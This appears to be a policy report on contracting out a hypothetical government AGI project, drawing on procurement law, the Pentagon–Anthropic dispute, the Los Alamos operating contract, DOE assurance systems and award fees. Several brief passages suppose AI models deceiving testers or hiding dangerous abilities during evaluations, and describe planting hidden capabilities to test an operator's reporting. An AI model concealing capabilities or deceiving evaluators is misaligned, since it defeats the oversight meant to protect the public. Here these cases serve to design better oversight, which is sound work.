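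The government would start an AGI project with little expertise of its own. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research group LawAI, found that most of the expertise needed in an AI security crisis is outside the government. Leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, while the government's teams are small and overextended. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, a top-level security clearance can take more than a year, and experts who own company shares may have conflicts of interest.

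In a court case against Anthropic, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers were defending the Pentagon's decision to exclude a supplier, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. But if they were right, an official asked to approve a training run would face the same problem.

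One remedy is to hire a second contractor to repeat the operator's most important tests. The rules allow this as work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. A competing AI company would have the skills but also a commercial interest in the result. A non-profit evaluator might need access and computing power that only the agency could provide.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are making decisions themselves or just approving the operator's. An official who has never rejected a recommendation may have received only good ones. Better evidence would be whether the agency's staff have run any tests themselves and can explain why the operator's conclusion follows from the results.

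### Eight decisions in an AGI project

The table below applies the doctrine to the hypothetical project, in which an AI company's subsidiary trains models at a government data center and the government owns the weights. No court or agency has ruled on these questions, so the entries are interpretations of the texts.

| Decision | Where the doctrine stands | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
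| Starting a major training run | Arguable | Plan the run and carry it out within approved limits |
| Setting a danger threshold | Clear: officials decide | Propose thresholds and estimate the risks of each |
| Judging whether a model has passed it | Arguable | Run the tests and recommend a finding |
| Writing the model's rules of conduct | Arguable | Draft the rules and train the model to follow them |
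| Using the model for AI research inside the project | Mostly silent | Probably decide alone, unless the contract forbids it |
| Releasing the weights | Clear: officials decide | Advise on misuse and prepare the files |
| Military use | Clear: officials decide | Maintain the model and train its users |
| Shutdown | Clear for a government order, silent on when the operator must stop by itself | Stop a run in an emergency, if the contract allows it |

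Whether a contractor may decide to start a training run depends on the run's scale and risk. Starting a small experimental run looks like the ordinary research choices that OFPP leaves to contractors. A run that uses most of the data center for months commits public money and property to one course and may create a dangerous system, so an official would probably have to approve it under the discretion test. The agency could approve runs in advance by setting limits on computing power, cost and expected capabilities. Congress could go further and require presidential consent, as it did for producing nuclear weapons.

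A danger threshold might be the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Choosing it means deciding how much risk the public should bear for faster progress. That is a value judgment made for the government. It also sets agency policy, a function on both OFPP's list and the FAR's. AI companies set such thresholds for their own models, but the operator of a government-owned project would be setting one for the government.

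Once officials have set a threshold, it is less clear whether the contractor may decide that a model has crossed it. If officials defined the threshold as a score on a fixed test, reporting the score would involve little discretion. Real evaluations require more judgment, for example about whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Under the FAR, contractors may provide inspection services, but only officials may approve federal inspections. By analogy, the operator could test the model and an official would sign the finding. However, the official would be most likely to simply ratify the operator's conclusion here, since the operator would have designed the tests, run them and interpreted the results.

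The model's rules of conduct are the written principles that developers train it to follow, including which requests it should refuse. For an experimental model, writing them is a technical task. If agencies later used the model to assess benefit claims or advise police, the rules would shape how the government treats people, and officials would have to approve them. Officials would also need to see tests of the trained model's behavior, because a model learns the rules imperfectly and the operator chooses the examples and rewards that determine what it learns.

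The largest gap concerns using the model to speed up the project's own AI research. Formally, this is a choice of research technique, which OFPP leaves to the contractor. But it could change the project more than any single training run, by shortening the time between one model and a much stronger one. The FAR requires a written determination only when officials submit or modify the statement of work. If the contract already covered "AI research", the operator could hand much of that research to the model without a new determination. The agency could close this gap with a contract clause or directive that requires approval for such use.

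Releasing weights is a simpler case because both lists include deciding what government property to dispose of and on what terms. The FAIR Act's definition also covers ultimate control over the use of intangible property, which matters because the operator might argue that publishing a copy disposes of nothing, since the government keeps the original. The rule would not give officials this control over a copy that the parent company owned.

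Military use is the clearest case. Only the government may command forces, direct intelligence operations or, under OFPP's list, engage in combat. The operator's engineers could keep the model running during an operation, much as contractors maintain other military systems. They would not be allowed to choose targets, or to adjust the model during a battle in ways that effectively chose them.

The discretion test works badly for shutdown because failing to act can also commit the government. An official can order the operator to stop, since ordering changes to contract work is an inherently governmental task. But if the operator sees signs of danger at night and lets a run continue, it has made the decision before any official knows of it. OFPP advises agencies to consider whether lack of time would weaken their control, and accepts that they may then have to do the work themselves to keep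 it. The agency could keep an employee on site around the clock with authority to stop the run, or require the operator to stop first and ask afterwards. Restarting would need the same approval as starting, and permanently deleting the weights would count as disposing of government property.

### When an AI system makes the decision

The doctrine's texts are written for decisions made by people, and they cover only who employs those people. If the operator used an AI system to decide which experiments to run, an agency could reasonably treat the choice as the operator's own and apply the usual tests. The outcome is less clear if the agency runs the model itself and acts on the output without review, because no contractor is then performing the function and this part of the FAR covers only contracts for services.

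OFPP's general policy still seems to call for human decisions, since it requires government action to result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An AI system isn't an official, but officials could arguably satisfy the policy by setting limits for the system, monitoring it and keeping the power to override it, as they would with a contractor. This oversight would be harder to do well at an AI system's speed, because an employee who has to approve thousands of decisions a day can't examine many of them.

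*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a different objection to replacing officials with AI. Officials and soldiers can refuse or delay unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the country's constitutional crisis in 2024, but an AI system built to follow instructions might not. The paper suggests training government AI systems to follow the law as well as their instructions, and requiring agencies to log their use of these systems. The inherently governmental rule would require neither. It is meant to keep public power with public employees, so it gives little protection if the government itself replaces them with AI.

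### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had the reverse dispute, over whether a contractor could limit what the government did. The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused the day before.

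President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The government also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

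Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet be used safely in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that supply-chain laws exist to stop hostile actors, not American companies that state their terms openly. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported a Pentagon spokesperson's response that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed largely about who should set the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that the military can't plan reliably if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

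In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had exclusive jurisdiction over the designation under the other law, upheld that designation by two votes to one.

The appeals court's majority held that a supply-chain risk doesn't require bad intent, so Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

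On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Whatever the outcome, Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By June, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, MeriTalk reported.

The doctrine of inherently governmental functions doesn't settle this dispute. Officials must decide how the military fights, but Anthropic wasn't making that decision for them by refusing to supply a product for certain purposes. The Pentagon could buy from someone else. A government AGI project might not have that option if only one company could run it.

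If the government owned the weights, the operator couldn't impose licence terms on the model. It could still train the model to refuse certain orders, and its staff could decline to remove those refusals. The appeals court's ruling gives the Pentagon a way to pressure the parent company, which would have other government business to lose. That pressure might prevent an operator from vetoing lawful policy, but it might also discourage one from insisting on a safety limit that officials found inconvenient.

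## How the operating contract divides responsibility

The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions limits what an operator may do. Within that limit, the operating contract determines who gives orders, who pays when work goes wrong and who must report problems.

Triad's contract to run Los Alamos is a convenient example because NNSA publishes it. NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, which combines the original contract with later changes, contains more than 200 pages of clauses. NNSA's web page *Los Alamos National Laboratory* labels such combined texts unofficial, and the original contract and each modification official. Triad took over the laboratory in November 2018. By the end of January 2026, the contract had passed modification 230, and NNSA had committed $32.1 billion in total. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, NNSA has extended the contract to October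 31, 2028, the longest term the contract allows.

### A broad duty and narrow orders

Triad must supply the staff, materials and services for the laboratory and "otherwise do all things necessary" for its efficient, effective and safe operation. An appendix describes the work, and work authorizations turn it into specific tasks. This broad duty suits research because nobody has to amend the contract whenever one experiment leads to another, but it also makes failure harder to prove. As GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) explains, a contractor whose costs the government reimburses promises its best efforts within the estimated cost, not a finished result.

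Only a contracting officer may change the contract's terms, waive a requirement or accept work that doesn't meet one. The officer also issues work authorizations and ranks them by priority. The officer's representatives, who are NNSA employees with written authority over particular areas, give routine technical instructions. A representative can tell Triad to shift effort within a task or pursue a certain line of inquiry, but can't authorize extra cost, a later delivery or a higher fee.

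Triad may accept these instructions only in writing. If it reasonably believes an instruction exceeds the representative's authority, it must hold off and notify the contracting officer, who decides in writing. These rules stop officials from informally committing the laboratory to new work, and Triad from using a spoken instruction to excuse an unauthorised project.

The contracting officer may order Triad to stop any or all of its work for 90 days, or longer if Triad agrees. The officer must then either cancel the order or terminate the work. If the work resumes and the stoppage has raised Triad's costs or caused delays, Triad can ask for a change in the schedule, the estimated cost or the fee. Triad must immediately stop any activity that imminently endangers people's lives or health or the environment. Any federal or contractor employee may tell it to do so without waiting for the contracting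 officer, who confirms the order in writing afterwards.

### Directives bind only once they are in the contract

DOE regulates its sites largely through directives, which are internal orders on matters such as security and nuclear safety. Triad must obey federal, state and local law in any case, but a directive binds it only after the contracting officer adds it to a list in the contract. The officer doesn't need Triad's consent but must first notify Triad, which has 30 days to report how the change would affect costs, schedules and technical work. The officer then decides, and must inform Triad at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

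The whole process can take much longer. On December 6, 2024, DOE issued an order on insider threats, such as employees who might leak secrets or sabotage equipment. A modification by the Department of Energy (2026) added it to Triad's list on January 21, 2026, more than 13 months later, although the entry cites a July 2025 letter about implementation. Fermilab, a DOE particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the same order as effective from May 28, 2025, almost eight months before it entered the contract for Triad's nuclear weapons laboratory.

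The consultation lets officials learn what a rule will cost before they impose it. Triad can also propose a commercial standard in place of a directive, and may use it if NNSA agrees that safety and security won't suffer. But an AGI project might need new rules quickly. If officials wrote a rule in response to an alarming test result, the operator could lawfully carry on as before for at least several weeks, unless the contract let the contracting officer impose urgent rules at once or stop the work in the meantime.

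### Key staff and subcontractors

NNSA has some control over Triad's most senior staff. For about three years after a key manager's appointment, Triad needs the contracting officer's written approval to remove or reassign that person. If it acts without approval, it forfeits three years of reimbursement for the position's salary and bonuses. The penalty discourages a bidder from winning the contract with impressive managers and then moving them elsewhere.

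NNSA's contracting officer can also make Triad take an employee off the work for being incompetent, careless or insubordinate, if the NNSA Administrator or the Secretary of Energy approves. This power extends to the laboratory director, Triad's most senior manager, if the contract is going seriously wrong. The clause makes an exception to protect people who give the President and Congress independent judgments about the nuclear stockpile. An AGI operator's safety evaluators might need similar protection from the agency, as well as from their own employer.

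Triad remains responsible for work it gives to subcontractors. It must pass on ("flow down") the contract's legal requirements and directives to subcontractors at every level, as far as its own compliance requires. Every subcontract for work at the site must also include the right to stop work in imminent danger. NNSA can insist on approving any subcontract, but it still holds Triad responsible if a subcontractor breaks a rule. Under the same clause, an AGI operator that hired another company to maintain its servers would still be responsible for following a rule on protecting model weights.

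### Who owns what the operator produces

The government owns the technical data and software that Triad first produces under the contract. Triad can generally withhold trade secrets and software developed at private expense. It may also put the data it produces to private use, subject to the contract's patent, security and other limits.

In the hypothetical AGI project, the same terms would let the operator withhold its parent company's training methods. The parent company could also use the project's discoveries in its commercial models, unless the agency classified the discoveries or wrote a stricter clause.

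### Who pays for a mistake

Triad pays for running the laboratory from a special bank account that the government funds, and the unspent balance remains government property. Apart from its fee and a few approved items, Triad may use the account only for "allowable" costs. These must be reasonable, belong to this contract and comply with the contract's other limits and the federal cost rules. The contracting officer decides what qualifies. NNSA won't normally cover Triad's head-office expenses, meals and snacks, or executive pay above a federal limit.

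The cost of fixing an honest mistake can be allowable. Suppose Triad's technicians install a cooling system badly and the repair costs $2 million. NNSA can make Triad redo the work for no additional fee, but the clause doesn't make Triad pay for the labour and materials, so the government could pay for the same job twice. If redoing the work can't fix the defect, NNSA can reduce the fee to reflect the work's lower value. If Triad doesn't correct the problem promptly, NNSA can bring in someone else or terminate the contract. To make Triad pay the $2 million, the contracting officer would have to disallow the cost, for example because Triad had spent an unreasonable amount. NNSA could then deduct the money from Triad's fee.

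The terms are stricter for some kinds of work. NNSA can set a fixed price for a construction project of more than $50 million, and Triad would have to pay any overrun. If Triad delays another contractor's construction project by failing to cooperate, it must pay the added cost. Triad can also lose some or all of its fee for serious lapses in safety or secrecy, or for failing to report them. But the fee is only about $50 million a year, while NNSA has committed an average of more than $4 billion a year to the contract. Under their guarantee, each of Triad's three parent organisations is liable for all of Triad's performance, not just a third.

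Triad isn't responsible for its predecessors' mistakes. DOE covers civil liabilities, including fines, that arise from anything that happened before November 1, 2018. In return, Triad must inspect the site, tell the contracting officer about problems it finds, and answer for anything it makes worse. Few companies would take over a site with decades of contamination on other terms. In an AGI project, it could be hard to tell which operator caused a problem. If a second operator retrained the first operator's model and the model later behaved dangerously, each could plausibly blame the other.

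### "What" and "how"

Under the contract, NNSA decides what work Triad should do and what requirements apply, and oversees the results. Triad is to use its "expertise and ingenuity" to choose among acceptable ways of doing the work. This division makes sense if the operator has most of the expertise, since officials who dictated methods would waste the knowledge they were paying for.

In practice, NNSA often decides how Triad does the work, as well as what work it does. Many directives prescribe procedures. Triad needs approval to spend money on any conference it sponsors that will cost DOE more than $100,000. One clause set deadlines for training supervisors and required Triad to have Fluor, an engineering company, help re-examine at-risk construction projects. If Triad doesn't comply with NNSA's requirements, the agency may tell it how to complete the work.

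When both sides have influenced the method, each can blame the other after an accident. NNSA can argue that Triad chose the procedure, and Triad can reply that NNSA approved it, imposed the requirement behind it or allowed too little money to do the job safely. The contract is meant to rule out part of Triad's defence. It makes Triad responsible for finding and correcting its own deficiencies whether or not NNSA has evaluated them, and NNSA's oversight doesn't reduce that responsibility.

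But a more specific clause can shift responsibility back to the agency. In 2020 NNSA added a task to recover radioactive material from a research institute in Albuquerque. Triad had to write a detailed plan, and by approving it, the contracting officer would acknowledge that it met the contract's requirements, so work that followed the plan would count as compliant. If the plan had contained a dangerous error, NNSA could hardly have penalised Triad for following it.

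An agency that wants to keep the operator fully responsible therefore has a reason to approve as little as possible, but it then learns less about what the operator is doing. This would be an especially bad trade in AI, where the method largely determines the product. Suppose an agency asks for a model that can do a certain kind of research by a certain date, and the operator chooses a training method that also teaches the model to deceive its testers. The operator chose the method, but the agency's goal and deadline made a quicker, riskier one attractive. If officials had reviewed the method beforehand, they would share more of the blame, but they could also have prevented the problem.

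### How operators check their own work

Federal staff are too few to check everything that contractors do, so DOE relies heavily on what it calls contractor assurance systems, through which operators find, report and correct their own failures. GAO lists the six elements that DOE's order on oversight requires:

- a method for checking that the assurance system itself works
- rigorous and credible self-assessments, which must cover activities where a failure could have serious consequences
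- a documented system for recording problems and ranking them by risk and priority
- timely communication with the contracting officer
- continuous improvement, including lessons from earlier work
- measures and targets for performance, with comparisons to other DOE contractors, industry and research institutions

The contractor designs the system and sends a description to the contracting officer for approval, usually within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract. Federal officials can then inspect less often or less thoroughly where the system is reliable, and should inspect more where performance is declining. They must do a minimum amount of inspection however good the system looks, and must check safety controls at nuclear facilities themselves. Triad's contract also reserves NNSA's right to set the level of oversight, and requires Triad to give its overseers complete access to facilities,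 information and staff.

This lets a small federal staff concentrate on the greatest risks. But officials judge how far to trust an operator partly from the operator's own reports, and few reported problems may mean either that the site is well run or that nobody is checking carefully. DOE is revising its directives, and Fermilab removed the oversight order from its list of directives in August 2025, so the order no longer applies in the same way everywhere.

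### GAO's study of three cleanup contracts

In August 2026 GAO reported on how assurance systems had worked under three contracts to clean up nuclear contamination, at Hanford in Washington State, Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos. The Los Alamos contractor was N3B, a separate company from Triad. These contracts didn't cover running a laboratory, but the contractors worked under the same DOE order on assurance systems as laboratory operators.

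Neither DOE nor its Office of Environmental Management, which oversees the cleanup, had ever defined what makes such a system effective. The office's Hanford and Idaho field offices still declared their contractors' systems effective for 2021 and 2022, the latest declarations available to GAO. The Los Alamos field office reached no conclusion but listed several concerns.

At Hanford, the contractor later reviewed a sample of 33 problems from the two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them. In Idaho, the contractor recorded 15 incidents in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. Most happened during routine work, when people failed to wear radiation monitors or ignored safety boundaries. An Idaho official noted that the assurance system had revealed a pattern, but only after 15 incidents. Without a definition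 of effectiveness, officials couldn't say whether this was a success or a failure.

The most disruptive failure was at Los Alamos, where N3B discovered in 2023 that employees at three nuclear facilities lacked proper qualifications for tasks including handling nuclear materials. The resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days. A separate review requested by N3B's senior managers found that employees were reluctant to enter problems in the tracking system and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. Yet in deciding N3B's fee for the same year, officials listed its greater participation in the assurance system as a strength.

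Much of what the contractors recorded never reached headquarters. The Hanford contractor identified 2,734 problems in fiscal year 2024, and the field office tracked 346 for that contractor. Headquarters tracked 64 across all its cleanup sites for 2024 and 2025 together. Headquarters can't track every minor problem, but its officials couldn't explain how they had chosen the 64. They didn't know about the 15 Idaho incidents, although the field office said it had included the incidents in a report to headquarters. Headquarters also hadn't carried out its planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

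GAO found that between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, the office hadn't used any of the three contracts to hold a contractor accountable for poor assurance. Some contractors lost part of their fees in those years, but GAO found no evidence that poor assurance was the reason. One contracting officer explained that other priorities had come first when incentives were set.

Meanwhile the office was losing the people who could check the contractors' reports. Its staff fell by a third between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and 62 percent of positions in its Los Alamos field office were vacant at the end of that period. Officials told GAO that they expected to rely more on assurance systems because of the staff shortage, whereas DOE's policy is to inspect less when a contractor has earned trust.

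GAO cautions that three contracts can't represent all of DOE's contractors. In 2024, a broader review by DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, an internal body that doesn't manage the sites, examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites, only three of them cleanup sites. It found that contractors had managed 25 percent of the problems inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of violations and shortcomings in nuclear safety as suggestions, lessons learned or optional improvements, so nobody fixed them promptly, if at all.

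The contractors' own reviews did uncover much of the damaging evidence in GAO's report, including the bad closures at Hanford and the lapses in training at Los Alamos. The systems were better at finding problems than at getting them ranked correctly, fixed and reported to an official with the power to intervene.

DOE agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. It said it would define effectiveness with specific criteria, standardise the information it collects, assess how field offices oversee contractors, and review how contracts set expectations and consequences. But after a 2022 report by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal safety body, DOE had already agreed that it needed better criteria, and in January 2026 officials at the cleanup office's headquarters were unaware of any concrete steps to develop them.

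### Reporting a dangerous capability

Suppose an evaluator working for the operator of the invented AGI project finds that a partly trained model can attack a power grid's control systems, which earlier models couldn't do. Under an assurance system like DOE's, the evaluator would record the finding and a manager would rate its seriousness. The operator would notify the contracting officer and propose a remedy, such as restricting access to the model or changing its training. Someone would then test whether the remedy worked before closing the case.

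This could fail in the same ways as it did at the cleanup sites. The evaluator might hesitate to record a finding that could delay the training run. A manager might label the finding an interesting observation rather than a danger. The operator might train the model to refuse the test questions and close the case, even though the model could still carry out the attack if someone phrased the request differently. And the field office might brief headquarters only on the project's progress, as cleanup field offices often did.

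The emergency clause in Triad's contract might not cover a dangerous ability found in a test, because the ability doesn't put anyone in imminent danger until someone uses it or the model acts on its own. The AGI contract would need its own list of events that the operator must report within hours. These could include a model crossing a danger threshold, signs that it hides abilities during tests, and unauthorised access to its weights. The operator should also have to report any required test that it skipped, since otherwise it could avoid reporting a bad result by not running the test.

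To check these reports, the agency would need access to the operator's tracking system and the raw records of its tests, including abandoned tests. It would also need specialists who could understand these records, and computers outside the operator's control for testing a copy of the model. Officials could then pick test records at random and check whether the operator had reported their results.

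The agency could also test the assurance system directly. For instance, it could have an outside laboratory train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, give it to the operator's evaluators among other models, and see whether a warning reached the contracting officer in time. The share of planted problems that the operator caught and reported would give the agency a measure of effectiveness, which DOE's cleanup office lacked. The measure would be imperfect because a real model might hide its abilities in ways nobody had thought to imitate.

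If the operator lost money whenever it found a dangerous ability, it would have a reason to search less thoroughly. The agency could instead penalise late or missing reports. Triad's contract reduces the problem somewhat by treating a contractor's own discovery of a failure as a reason for a smaller fee cut. It also bars reimbursement for the costs of nondisclosure agreements that don't preserve employees' rights to report wrongdoing or danger to Congress or an inspector general. A similar rule would give an AGI evaluator a way to report a finding that managers had suppressed.

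Reducing inspections as trust grows would be riskier at an AGI project than at a cleanup site. Much cleanup work is repetitive, so a contractor that reported its problems honestly last year will probably do so again. A new AI model may have abilities that the previous tests weren't designed to find, and a more capable model may be better at concealing them. The agency would therefore have reason to test every major model itself, even if the operator had reported reliably on the last one.

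## Award fees and what they reward

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government covers the operator's costs whether the work is good or bad, so DOE relies on the fee to reward good work. Part of the fee is fixed, and the operator normally receives it whatever its rating. The rest, the award fee, is at risk. In fiscal year 2024, Triad could earn $52.9 million in fees for operating Los Alamos. It received the fixed $25.1 million and $25.4 million of the $27.8 million at risk (Robbins 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*).

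Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.401 General* (2026), an award fee suits work for which an agency can't usefully set objective targets beforehand, as is true of most research. But an April executive order makes fixed-price contracts the default and tells agencies to try to renegotiate their ten largest contracts of other kinds (Barber, 2026, *Trump order seeks shift to firm fixed-price government contracts*). Above a set value, $10 million for most agencies, the *FAR Overhaul* now requires the agency head to justify in writing any contract that isn't fixed-price, but it exempts research and development. An AGI project could therefore probably still pay an award fee.

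### From a rating to a payment

Before each fiscal year, NNSA issues an evaluation plan that sets goals for the operator and divides the award fee among them. For fiscal year 2025, NNSA (2024) gave Triad six goals. Nuclear weapons work carried 35 percent of the award fee; global nuclear security and science carried 10 percent each; and operations, construction and leadership carried 15 percent each.

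NNSA gives Triad feedback twice during the year. At the end of the year, Triad submits an assessment of its own performance. Officials consider this along with audits, inspections and data from Triad's assurance system, then rate Triad's performance on each goal. A senior official, called the fee-determining official, then decides the payment. Triad may ask to meet this official to make its case, but the government alone makes the decision.

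The ratings come from a scale in the federal rules:

| Rating | Share of award fee | What the contractor did |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Exceeded almost all significant criteria |
| Very Good | 76–90% | Exceeded many of them |
| Good | 51–75% | Exceeded some of them |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Met the contract's overall requirements |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Failed to meet them |

The scale dates from 2009. Some Defense Department programmes had been paying as much as 84 percent of the award fee for merely satisfactory work, and some agencies let contractors try again the next year for money they had failed to earn. The 2009 rule banned these second chances because, according to the Federal Register notice, they weakened the effect of a bad rating.

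The calculation itself is simple:

*fee earned = fee available × (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …)*

Suppose an operator can earn a fee of up to $50 million, with 60 percent of it for the mission, 25 percent for operations and 15 percent for security. If it scores 95 percent on the mission, 85 percent on operations and only 40 percent on security, its weighted score is 84.25 percent (57 + 21.25 + 6), and it earns about $42.1 million. Its poor security costs it $4.5 million.

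Its overall rating is still Very Good, and would have been even if it had scored zero on security, which would have left it with 78.25 percent and $39.1 million. The weights also affect where the operator puts its best people. One point on the mission is worth $300,000 and one point on security $75,000. Moving staff from security to research therefore raises the fee as long as the operator loses fewer than four points on security for each point it gains on the mission.

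Officials can depart from this calculation. Under NNSA's plan, the dollar amounts are guidelines, and a significant failure in any one goal may reduce the overall rating. The operator can't know in advance how large that reduction would be.

### Los Alamos in 2025

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) rated Triad Very Good and awarded it 89 percent of the fee at risk. The formula gives almost the same result, 88.6 percent, or about $25.2 million:

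| Goal | Weight | Score | Available | Earned by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 35% | 90% | $10.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | 93% | $2.8 million | $2.6 million |
| Science and technology | 10% | 98% | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Operations ("mission enablement") | 15% | 85% | $4.3 million | $3.6 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | 15% | 75% | $4.3 million | $3.2 million |
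| Leadership | 15% | 93% | $4.3 million | $4.0 million |

That year Triad helped deliver the first B61-13 bomb a year ahead of schedule and restored a plutonium recycling process that the laboratory had lost in 2013. But NNSA found that many of the most important construction projects were late or over budget, and criticised "a lack of urgency". Triad lost about $1.1 million in fees for this. Its total loss for the year was about $3.3 million, less than a tenth of a percent of what the laboratory spends.

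Security is one of seven objectives under operations, alongside safety, finance, legal work, computing, emergency management and business services. The plan doesn't weight the objectives individually. If they counted equally, earning no credit for security would cost Triad about $610,000 for the year. But NNSA describes safety and security as implicit in every goal, so a serious lapse could also lower the scores for other goals.

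The "Excellent" rating for leadership is the hardest to reconcile with the text beneath it, because "Excellent" is supposed to mean that no significant issues existed. NNSA reported that Triad had been slow to tell its local overseers about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and environmental releases. It also found that Triad's efforts to improve its assurance system hadn't consistently produced information that NNSA could rely on. Triad can learn from a close reading of the report that NNSA wants faster warnings, but it lost only about $300,000 in fees on the entire goal.

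### Ratings that barely differ

Triad's 89 percent tied for the lowest overall rating at NNSA's eight main sites in fiscal year 2025, but the highest was only 92 percent, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* and NNSA's fee letter for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A 92 percent rating would have earned Triad about $850,000 more. It would be surprising, though possible, for the eight operators' performance to differ so little, because their work includes making bombs, running supercomputers and detonating explosives in tunnels.

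Separate fees for large projects can reveal more about an operator's performance. The operator of Savannah River earned 89 percent for its general work in 2025. But for its management of a new plutonium plant, NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2025) gave it only 39 percent on the subjective criteria and 40 percent of the incentive fee, which depends on defined milestones. Exchange Monitor put the incentive fee earned at about $13 million out of a possible $32 million. If the plant had been part of the general construction goal, the operator's good work elsewhere would have hidden much of this failure.

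A separate fee didn't work as well at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where the operator was building the Uranium Processing Facility. For fiscal year 2024, NNSA awarded the operator 88 percent of the project's award fee and all of its incentive fee, even though the project was billions of dollars over budget. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that NNSA's major projects had overrun their approved budgets by a combined $4.8 billion by June 2025, and that two buildings at this facility accounted for about 80 percent of the overrun. Both assessments could be fair, since a contractor can meet one year's milestones on a project that went wrong years earlier, and GAO blamed vendors and rising prices as well as contractors' management.

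In its August 2026 study of cleanup contracts, GAO found another way a fee can become disconnected from performance. Field offices rated contractors' assurance systems within broad categories such as "management", so outsiders couldn't tell how much money depended on those systems. More precise measures have their own problems. Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in showing favourable figures, and warned that paying for the number of self-assessments could produce many poor ones.

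*Turning the Page*, a joint paper by the Center for American Progress, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Heritage Foundation, proposed that DOE stop supervising individual decisions and instead judge operators through an expanded annual evaluation. Laboratory managers would waste less time on approvals, but DOE would then depend on ratings that hardly differ between operators at the weapons sites.

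### Extra years as a reward

An agency can also use an award-term clause, under which good ratings add years to the operator's contract and bad ones can force the operator to compete for it sooner. Los Alamos National Security (LANS), which ran the laboratory before Triad, could extend its original seven-year term to 20 years this way.

For an operator earning $50 million a year, another year on the contract is worth far more than a few points on its rating. The extra year also saves the parent organisations the expense and risk of a new bid. But a long-running contract is hard to take away if the operator does well for a decade and then declines.

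Triad's contract instead had a five-year base period and five one-year options, which NNSA could use or decline. Agencies also extend contracts for reasons other than performance. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) records an extension without competition for the operator of Lawrence Livermore. The extension helped NNSA space out its competitions so that more companies would bid. An operator that expects an extension for administrative reasons has less need to perform well to get it.

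### Cutting the fee after a serious failure

DOE has a stronger penalty than a low score. A separate clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), makes the whole fee, including the fixed part, depend on compliance with rules on safety, health, the environment and classified information. The contracting officer can cut the fee without the operator's consent, by an amount that depends on the severity of the failure:

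- **First degree, 26 to 100 percent.** Examples are a violation that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker, and one that puts Top Secret information at risk.
- **Second degree, 11 to 26 percent.** This covers failures such as a breakdown of the safety management system or a risk to Secret information.
- **Third degree, up to 11 percent.** Failing to fix known deficiencies can fall here, as can putting Confidential information at risk.

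In the invented example, a first-degree failure would cost the operator at least $11 million of its $42.1 million, more than twice what it lost through its poor security score. Late reporting also counts as a failure, and failing to promptly report the loss of Top Secret information is a first-degree failure. But the contracting officer must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the operator had over the event.

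A senior DOE official must agree before the contracting officer cuts the fee. The same official must also agree if the contracting officer decides not to cut it after a failure that the clause covers, according to FindLaw's *Fee policy* (2025). This makes it harder for a field office to quietly forgive an operator it works with every day. Total reductions under the clause can't exceed the fee for the evaluation period, so an operator risks its profit but not its reimbursed costs.

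### The drum from Los Alamos

The best-known fee cut at Los Alamos followed an accident at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a DOE repository about 300 miles away, near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Workers there bury plutonium-contaminated waste in salt beds some 2,150 feet underground. In early 2014 Los Alamos was hurrying to send waste to the plant to meet a June 30 deadline. DOE had agreed to the deadline with the state after a wildfire came close to the laboratory in 2011, and it covered 3,706 cubic metres of waste stored above ground.

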